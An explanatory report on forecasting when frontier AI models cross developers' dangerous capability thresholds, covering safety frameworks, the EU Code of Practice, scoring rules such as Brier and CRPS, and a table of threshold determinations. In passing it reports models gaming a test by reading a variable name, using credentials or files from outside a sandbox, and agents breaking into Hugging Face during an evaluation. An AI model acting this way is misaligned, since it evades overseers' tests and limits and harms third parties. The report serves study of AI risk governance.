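# Baselines for forecasting when frontier AI models reach dangerous capability thresholds

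## Capability thresholds and how forecasts about them are scored

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer or regulator, at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. A typical example is a level at which the model could give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Several large AI developers publish such thresholds, test their new models against them and announce the results. A threshold determination is the developer's published decision that a model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has.

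Developers, regulators and researchers now want to forecast when an AI model will reach the next capability threshold, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes a request for such estimates. It is less clear how to judge them. Most new models reach no new threshold, so a forecaster who always predicts "nothing new" will usually be right. Some argue that a forecast should have to beat a simple rule like that before anyone relies on it. Others reply that benchmark scores, computing power and expert judgement carry information that no simple rule captures, or that forecasts should be judged by whether they lead to better decisions about safeguards.

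### How developers define the thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical capability could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

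The definitions become concrete only within a specific area. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, with no human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on defended targets, given only the goal.

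OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet European and Californian law, has numbered tiers. Its third cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold a forecaster is predicting does not rise as free tools improve.

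Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, lists version 2.2 as the latest as of November 2025. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons.

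Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, a model reaches the first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

These three definitions are similar but not identical. OpenAI's refers to novices and the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's to education and the type of weapon, and DeepMind's to resources and expected harm. People who work on the subject still tend to treat them as one threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers to adapt. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think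 had all taken a precautionary approach to their "equivalents" of METR's own biological threshold. Anyone who pools developers' records to calculate a rate is assuming that the thresholds are equivalent.

Threshold definitions also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. A forecast based on the 2025 text may come due under a different version, and two honest readers could score it differently unless the question names the version.

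### Ability, test score and determination

A forecast of when a model will reach a capability threshold can be about what the model can actually do, what it scores on a test, or what its developer announces. Forecasters often mix these up, although the dates can differ widely.

Nobody observes a model's real ability directly. For the biological threshold, that would mean knowing whether a novice with the model's help could make the weapon. The closest ethical substitute is a laboratory trial in which volunteers work on harmless tasks that need similar skills, some with the model's help and some without. These trials are slow and expensive, so a forecast about ability can take a long time to resolve, or never resolve at all.

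A forecast about a test score is much easier to settle. METR's example policy includes a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can succeed half of the time at attack exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. A forecaster can plot earlier models' results, extend the line and check the forecast on the day the next model comes out. However, METR cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly to capacity for real-world harm. For biology, its policy only presumes that a model has reached the tier if it matches the earlier precautionary cases on proxy benchmarks, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise.

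People decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI is fairly open about how it does this. Before release, its staff run automated evaluations that measure proxies for the capability, and they fix in advance the performance levels that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Because a good result does not establish that the model has reached it, though a poor one can help rule it out, OpenAI adds expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), outside consultation and costly third-party tests before making what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats the abilities found in any single attempt to draw them out as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, when it could not rule the threshold out.

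That last practice is a precautionary determination: a decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold without showing that it has. It can push a forecast of determinations well above a forecast of ability. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of really having the dangerous ability, expects the developer to declare the threshold reached 90% of the time if it does, and 25% of the time if it does not. The probability of a determination is then

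0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38,

almost double the probability of the ability itself. A developer with a more relaxed policy, who makes precautionary declarations only 5% of the time, would bring the figure down to 0.22 for exactly the same model.

The wording of a question can also decide its answer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, was at the Critical cyber level. By 1 September, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that the model met it. A question written in the spring about whether OpenAI would have a Critical model by the end of August would have needed to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts. A question that depends on a published determination can also stay open simply because a company holds back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT‑6.1 Astra (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

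Most of the scorable record nonetheless consists of determinations, because they are public and dated. The unit for counting them is the crossing, which is the first determination that places a developer's model at a higher threshold in a given risk domain. Later models at the same level do not count as new crossings.

### Who needs the forecasts, and what the EU requires

Developers have the most direct use for these forecasts, because safeguards take time to build and some must be in place before training ends. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the early evidence about Astra was one of the things that made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. A decent forecast a year earlier would have let it start that work under less pressure. Being ready probably matters more now, because OpenAI has since begun requiring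 a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to release.

Forecasts would also matter to any agreement between companies. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It suggests perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as part of a common measure. Developers have not yet agreed on such a measure, but if they did, their forecasts would all be about the same quantity.

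Regulators have less direct access to the evidence than developers do. When the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter warned that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules, seemed to lack the capacity to monitor frontier AI development. They wrote that nobody there was responsible for this work and asked for a foresight unit.

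The Code does give the AI Office some company forecasts to use. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Each signatory must write a safety framework with "systemic risk tiers", which this report calls capability thresholds. For each risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1, point 2(c) (full wording in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires the company to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys, including ones the company produces with other providers. The company must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

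Under that wording, the event is having a model above the tier, whether or not the company releases it, so the estimate concerns something outsiders may not see. The tiers are the company's own, so two estimates of "the next tier" can refer to quite different abilities. A time range with no probability attached also satisfies the measure, but nobody can score such a range properly. If a company writes "2027 to 2029" and the model arrives in 2030, readers can't tell whether the miss was a 1-in-20 surprise or a bad forecast. Point 2(c) also has no provision for checking old estimates against outcomes, though this would at least be feasible, since signatories must give each update of their framework a version number, a date and a list of changes.

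METR's example policy is more demanding than the Code about the form of the estimate. Its template, which uses cyberattack as the example, has blanks for companies to fill in with the probability of exceeding the current highest tier within some number of months and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the date of exceeding it. It also covers the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. A company that filled it in would produce a forecast that others could score.

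OpenAI has not publicly estimated when a model will exceed the tiers it sets for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Those tiers appear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the published summary of the framework it keeps for the Code. The fuller version that the AI Office receives may include estimates, since the Code protects confidential information. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk, so point 2(c) may require nothing there. The top cyber tier matches the Critical definition, which OpenAI believes Astra meets, so the company has no next cyber tier to forecast until it writes a fourth. METR's template addresses this problem with a commitment to always define at least one tier beyond current capabilities.

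The Code's signatories meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting and surveys experts, gave an introduction to forecasting, and participants discussed an anonymised forecast for the whole industry. Anonymity would appeal to companies that regard their training plans as secrets, and an aggregate forecast would fit the clause on estimates made with other providers. It would be less useful for telling which company forecasts well, because an outsider could score only the group. The group would also be small. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

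It is unclear whether the exercise has begun. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a digital-policy project's summary of the 17 July meeting, covers three topics: monitoring models after release, clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does, and copyright. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German account of the same meeting, also covers these topics and dates the AI Office's own report to 3 August.

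### Baselines and scores

A baseline is a simple forecasting rule whose score a more elaborate forecast should beat. The modal baseline is to always predict the most common past outcome, which for thresholds is usually "no new threshold reached". The cohort baseline is to predict the rate at which comparable models or developers crossed a threshold, or the typical date when they did. If 20% of comparable releases crossed a threshold, the forecast for the next release is 20%. A richer forecasting model uses information beyond this, such as benchmark scores, compute, time trends or expert judgement.

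Counting right and wrong answers is a poor way to compare them. A forecaster who said 40% and one who said 1% would both count as having predicted "no". The usual remedy for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities p and the outcomes o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30%, for example, does best by saying 30%. The logarithmic score, another common rule, shares this property but gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A single crossing would give the modal baseline an infinitely bad score that later forecasts couldn't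 improve, so the Brier score is more practical for this comparison.

The skill score turns two Brier scores into a single figure for improvement:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

A value of 1 means perfection, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means that the baseline did better.

Suppose ten AI models are released and two of them cross a capability threshold. The modal baseline assigns each model a 0 probability of crossing. The cohort baseline assigns each one 0.2, a rate taken from earlier models elsewhere. A richer forecasting model assigns 0.6 to one of the two that cross, 0.1 to the other, and 0.15 to each of the eight that don't. The middle column below shows the resulting Brier scores. The right-hand column shows the scores if the AI model assigned 0.6 doesn't cross after all, with everything else unchanged.

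| Forecast | Brier score, two crossings | Brier score, one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Modal baseline | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Cohort baseline | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Richer model | 0.115 | 0.135 |

With two crossings, the richer model has a skill score of 0.43 against the modal baseline (1 − 0.115/0.200) and 0.28 against the cohort baseline. With one crossing, its skill score is −0.35 against both. A single determination, perhaps a precautionary one that could have gone either way, therefore decides whether the model does better or worse than both baselines. Ten releases is a realistic record length for a single developer.

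The two baselines are also closer to each other than they look. If crossings happen at rate r and a forecaster gives the same probability q every time, the Brier score works out as

r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

For the modal baseline, q is 0 and the expression reduces to r. For a cohort baseline with exactly the right rate, it is r(1 − r), so the skill score against the modal baseline is r. Knowing the true rate therefore improves the score by 20% when one release in five crosses a threshold, and by 2% when one in fifty does. A mistaken cohort rate still beats the modal baseline if it is above zero and below twice the true rate. If the comparison group crosses thresholds more than twice as often as the developer in question, the modal baseline, which always forecasts "no", scores better than the cohort baseline.

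These scores depend on what counts as one trial, and there is no natural answer. The ten releases above could equally be thirty trials, if each model faces a separate decision in biology, cyber and self-improvement. The same two crossings then give the modal baseline a Brier score of 0.067 instead of 0.200, although neither the events nor anyone's foresight has changed. Brier scores from studies that define trials differently are not comparable, and anyone publishing a skill score should say what they counted as a trial.

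Some questions have more than two possible answers, such as whether a model will be below High, at High or at Critical. If it reaches Critical, a forecaster who expected High should receive a smaller penalty than one who was sure the model would stay below High. The ranked probability score does this by using cumulative probabilities. At each boundary between levels, the scorer takes the forecast probability that the outcome falls below the boundary, subtracts 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. A forecaster certain of "below High" scores 1 if the model turns out to be High and 2 if it turns out to be Critical. With only two levels, the ranked probability score equals the Brier score.

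For dates, which are what point 2(c) of the EU measure concerns, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score. The forecast is a curve F(t), the probability that the crossing has happened by time t, and the scorer integrates the squared gap between that curve and what took place:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

Here T is the actual date, and the bracketed term is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The result is in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, it equals the size of the miss, so a crossing six months after that date scores six months. A forecaster who spreads probability sensibly around the right period gets a lower score, which is better. The percentiles in METR's template are enough to draw a rough curve, and the skill score works as before, with the spread of dates among comparable developers as the cohort baseline.

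Many forecast crossings have not happened yet, so T is unknown and forecasts of their dates cannot be fully scored. Yes-or-no questions with a deadline avoid this problem. The scorer can integrate only up to today, which penalises people who expected the crossing too early but cannot yet penalise those who expect it too late. Dropping the unresolved cases would be worse, since it would leave only the thresholds that models have already reached and make forecasts of early crossings look better than they were.

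## The record of threshold decisions by AI developers

Developers announce most threshold determinations in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The record is short, and most of it comes from OpenAI. In its first system card under the current Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were below the High threshold in all three domains. It has since announced one crossing in biology and two in cybersecurity.

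Developers first acted on dangerous capability thresholds in biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and misuse controls, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for known weapons. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind took a similar precaution with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. The three companies acted within about three months of each other, and none claimed to have shown that its model had the dangerous ability.

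The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, again as a precaution. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical, and on 3 September it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

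OpenAI released two more models rated Critical in the autumn. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra was released in October to all paying ChatGPT users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of vetted customers. Neither release counts as a crossing, since Astra had already reached that level.

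Anthropic now calls its biological and chemical thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the most convenient source is the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of tests and classifications at eight developers.

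In the table below, "measured" means the developer reported a finding that a model had or had not reached a threshold. "Precautionary" keeps its earlier meaning and also covers cases where the developer said only that it could not rule the threshold out. The table is a selection, and a full list would have many more releases and possibly more crossings. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025.

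| Date | Developer | Model | Determination | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | Below High in biology and chemistry, cyber and self-improvement | Measured |
| Apr 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | No classification published | None |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards activated for CBRN weapons | Precautionary |
| Mid-2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the first levels for CBRN, cyber, AI research and instrumental reasoning | Measured |
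| Jul 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| Aug 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | First CBRN level possibly reached | Precautionary |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | Test scores published, no classification | None |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precautionary |
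| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | CB-1 safeguards kept; CB-2 not reached | CB-1 precautionary, CB-2 measured |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | High in biology and chemistry and in cyber; below High in self-improvement | Precautionary; self-improvement measured |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna (updated) | Same as July | Same as July |
| 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | Critical in cyber not ruled out | Precautionary |
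| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber; High in biology and chemistry; below High in self-improvement | Biology precautionary; others measured |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, Luna | High in biology and chemistry and in cyber; below High in self-improvement | Precautionary; self-improvement measured |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Critical in cyber | Measured |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyber | Measured |
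| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 and AI research thresholds not reached | Measured |

### Three ways to count

Counted by release, the table has 22 models with a determination. Five of them brought a threshold crossing: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. This 23% rate is too high for a typical release because the releases missing from the table are mostly routine. One of these is GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which came out eleven weeks before GPT-5.6.

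The sample falls to nine when counted by developer and domain. OpenAI has three domains, Google DeepMind has four, and Anthropic has two, which are chemical and biological weapons and AI research. One of Google DeepMind's domains is instrumental reasoning, its term for the kind of reasoning a model would need to deceive its overseers. Developers have announced at least one threshold crossing in four of the nine (44%).

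Counting only first crossings leaves five events. Developers announced four of them as precautions. The fifth, Astra's, began as a precaution and became a measured finding 25 days later, so it is the only case available for forecasting demonstrated ability.

As a cohort baseline, the 23% fits questions about the next release, and the 44% fits questions about whether a developer will cross a threshold at least once in a domain over some twenty months. Both percentages are based on the same five events.

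### Why the decisions are hard to compare

Whether a gain in cyber capability counts as a threshold crossing depends on how the developer defines its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic assessed cyber capabilities in late 2025 but had no formal threshold for them at any safety level, so a model could become very good at hacking without crossing one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. OpenAI would have had to rate a similar model on its cyber scale.

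Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the capability level itself. Given the same evidence, a company without alert thresholds might have made a precautionary determination, which would have added another crossing to the table.

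Developers also test differently, even when they start from the same questions. Several companies use a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI requires a model to pick every correct statement in a list, Google DeepMind has used a single-choice version, and xAI used only the questions without images. Scores also depend on how the tester counts refusals. OpenAI's raw score for Astra was 55.8%, which rises to 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, excluded refusals, and got 57.8%.

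All three scores are far above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, so the choice made no difference. But on another OpenAI test, which has 60 questions about the tacit knowledge behind laboratory work, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%.

The tests also change. Before rating Astra, OpenAI retired the evaluations it had used for High cyber capability, because recent models had saturated them. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability. In one of those, some early versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI calls the thresholds for the new tests preliminary and expects to change them. A forecaster who had fitted a trend to scores on the discontinued tests would have had no new scores to check it against.

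OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based on mixed evidence. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four High tests, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because models may have saturated them. Astra fell short on the fourth, which asks models to fix errors in common laboratory protocols. OpenAI added that laboratory studies with volunteers might eventually change its conclusion. The labels themselves are also uncertain. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the models as High, while a month later it described GPT-5.6 Sol as having been assessed at High in cyber; the table follows the card.

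Framework revisions make threshold decisions even harder to compare over time. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI also separated its tracked categories from "research categories", such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), for which it was still developing threat models. A model can improve greatly in a research category without triggering a threshold decision.

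OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) covers a research tool built on an early version of o3. OpenAI assessed that version under its old framework, then assessed o3 itself under the new one two months later. A Medium rating under the old framework translates only to "below High" under the new one, so a backtest that spans April 2025 has to discard some of the information in the older cards.

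Anthropic's revision of February 2026 changed the kind of event recorded in the table. The 2025 event is the activation of a package of safeguards, ASL-3, whereas the 2026 entries are findings about the capability thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Treating ASL-3 and CB-1 as one series is reasonable, since both concern help with known weapons, but that is the analyst's decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The two negative CB-2 findings, in June and November, may therefore be based on slightly different definitions of the threshold.

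*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened between versions. It argues that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat from a commitment. Similarly, when a company reports no threshold crossing, forecasters cannot easily tell whether its models improved slowly or the company moved the threshold.

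Many developers publish no finding on whether their models have crossed a threshold. Meta said that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help people attack others with chemical or biological weapons, but it disclosed neither the methods nor a classification. xAI published benchmark scores for Grok 4 without relating them to any threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the eight developers had published nothing on AI research and development. These gaps have a large effect on a cohort baseline. All three developers that classified their models against a biological threshold had crossed it by August 2025, a rate of 100%. If the other five were all below an equivalent threshold, the rate was 3 in 8, or 38%. Nobody outside those companies knows which rate is closer to the truth, though unpublished findings are probably negative more often than published ones.

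### Thresholds not yet reached

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had not announced a model at High in self-improvement or at Critical in biology, and Anthropic had not announced a CB-2 crossing. Statisticians call such cases censored because the forecaster knows that the waiting time is longer than the period observed so far, but not how much longer.

OpenAI's record gives an idea of how large the error is when a forecaster leaves them out. Measured from April 2025, OpenAI crossed three of its six thresholds after about 3, 10 and 17 months, an average of 10 months. The other three have stood for more than 19 months without a crossing. A better estimate divides the total waiting time, for crossed and uncrossed thresholds alike, by the number of crossings:

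(3 + 10 + 17 + 3 × 19.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 29.5 months.

That is almost three times as long. The calculation assumes that every threshold is equally likely to be crossed in any month, which is untrue because a model cannot reach Critical in a domain before High. It still shows how much of the information comes from the thresholds that have not been crossed.

The usual statistical corrections assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to the event itself, which is doubtful here. A company may hold back a model because it looks dangerous, leaving no system card for the model most likely to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI has already withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may also rewrite a threshold once its models get close to it, so the record never shows the old one being crossed.

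### Why successive releases are not independent

Several entries in the table are barely separate decisions. OpenAI covered three GPT-5.6 models in one card with one set of ratings, and repeated those ratings in August when it released updated versions of two of them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so tallying by release counts one CB-2 decision twice.

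Developers also use results from one model to judge another. OpenAI did not run separate tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced its rating of GPT-5 thinking by comparing it with its rating of ChatGPT agent. Once a precautionary rating is in place, developers tend to keep it. GPT-6 Sol and Luna each scored above the indicative threshold on only two of the four High tests in biology, one fewer than Astra, and OpenAI still treated both as High. A developer would presumably keep a safeguard when in doubt and drop it only with positive evidence that the model was safe.

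Forecasters cannot assume that every model in a family will share the flagship's rating. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical in cyber three weeks after the flagship, Astra, reached that level. On a test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Astra wrote working exploits for 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol for at most 5.5% and Luna for none.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much dependence costs. If n releases have an average correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the overall rate as

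n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. OpenAI has 15 releases in the table. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two independent releases, and with 0.8 little more than one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for threshold determinations, but for models that share weights and a system card it must be close to 1.

Adding other companies to the record helps less than it might seem, because they buy tests from the same suppliers and can read each other's system cards. Stelling and colleagues found that several also define risk relative to what competitors have already released. The three biological threshold crossings of 2025 may have come close together because the models had similar abilities, or because the first company to take precautions made it harder for the others not to, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

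### Whether a forecast of decisions is a forecast of danger

People who treat determinations as a usable proxy can point to Astra, whose higher rating came with a large increase in what the model could do. OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used browser and an operating system kernel to attack and did not steer its research. In 29 hours it built a working exploit chain for a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and in another 12 it adapted the chain to the official release. It also took control of the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates one level lower, solved 34.

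Later Critical ratings also came with practical results. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and to help develop exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities.

Precautionary decisions also carry some information. In the first section's invented example of the more cautious developer, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability rises from 20% to 47% if the developer declares that the model has reached the threshold, and falls to 3% if it decides that the model is below it. On these numbers, even a cautious company's decisions would be worth forecasting, and its negative decisions would be especially informative.

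Critics reply that nobody knows the real error rates and that the decisions depend heavily on judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that company commitments were too vague to be used to predict decisions. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Thezvi describes Anthropic's marginal assessments as a matter of "vibes", although he thinks most turn out well. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided this was below CB-2. Thezvi agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

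Thezvi also disputes a second decision about Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's finding that the model had not reached the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Thezvi argues that Anthropic could not be confident in a negative finding after that. The comparison is imperfect because METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close. Informed people can evidently read similar evidence and put a model on opposite sides of a threshold, so a forecast of this decision would have been partly a forecast of Anthropic's judgement.

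Even Astra's measured rating was open to disagreement. OpenAI's Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own browser and kernel tests supported the rating more, and OpenAI gave them enough weight to conclude that Astra had met the threshold.

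How dangerous a model is depends not only on its abilities but also on who can use it, what safeguards it has and how it behaves. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios in which it had the opportunity, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This one kind of risk fell sharply, but the CB-2 finding did not change. Access can vary just as much between models at the same level. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, but anyone can pay to use Terra, which has the same Critical rating and costs half as much as its predecessor.

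Harm can also occur before a developer determines that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and it says Astra was not involved. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. No new threshold crossing preceded that case either.

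The most direct way to check a determination that a model has crossed a threshold would be to see whether the anticipated harm followed. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing on that scale has followed any of the five crossings, but developers add safeguards to prevent it. The absence of such harm is therefore consistent with both a false alarm and safeguards that worked.

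Developers' threshold decisions are a much better proxy for actual capability in cybersecurity than in biology, because a developer can find out within days whether an exploit works. Developers declared all three biological crossings as a precaution, and the studies that could confirm or overturn them are slow. A forecast of the next biological determination is therefore mostly a forecast of when a company will no longer feel able to rule out the capability, and it should be labeled as such.

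## The case for simple baselines

Suppose a company reports 90% accuracy in forecasting whether its model releases would be found to cross a capability threshold. If 90% of those releases were found to cross no threshold, someone who answered "no" every time would have done just as well. People who favour simple baselines therefore credit forecasts with skill only if they beat, on the same cases, a rule that requires no insight.

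### Tornadoes, rain and railways

Meteorologists argued about simple baselines in 1884. That spring, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured a tornado. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

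Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of all occasions, but on 28 of the 100 for which he forecast one. If he had instead given a probability of 28% where he said yes and 0.85% where he said no, his Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.0153. Always giving 0% scores 0.0182, and always giving 1.8% scores 0.0179. Finley's score would have been 14% better than the 1.8% baseline's, although nobody could have known his two probabilities beforehand. Comparison with a baseline shows how little his 96.6% accuracy meant, but with a suitable score it also shows that he had some skill.

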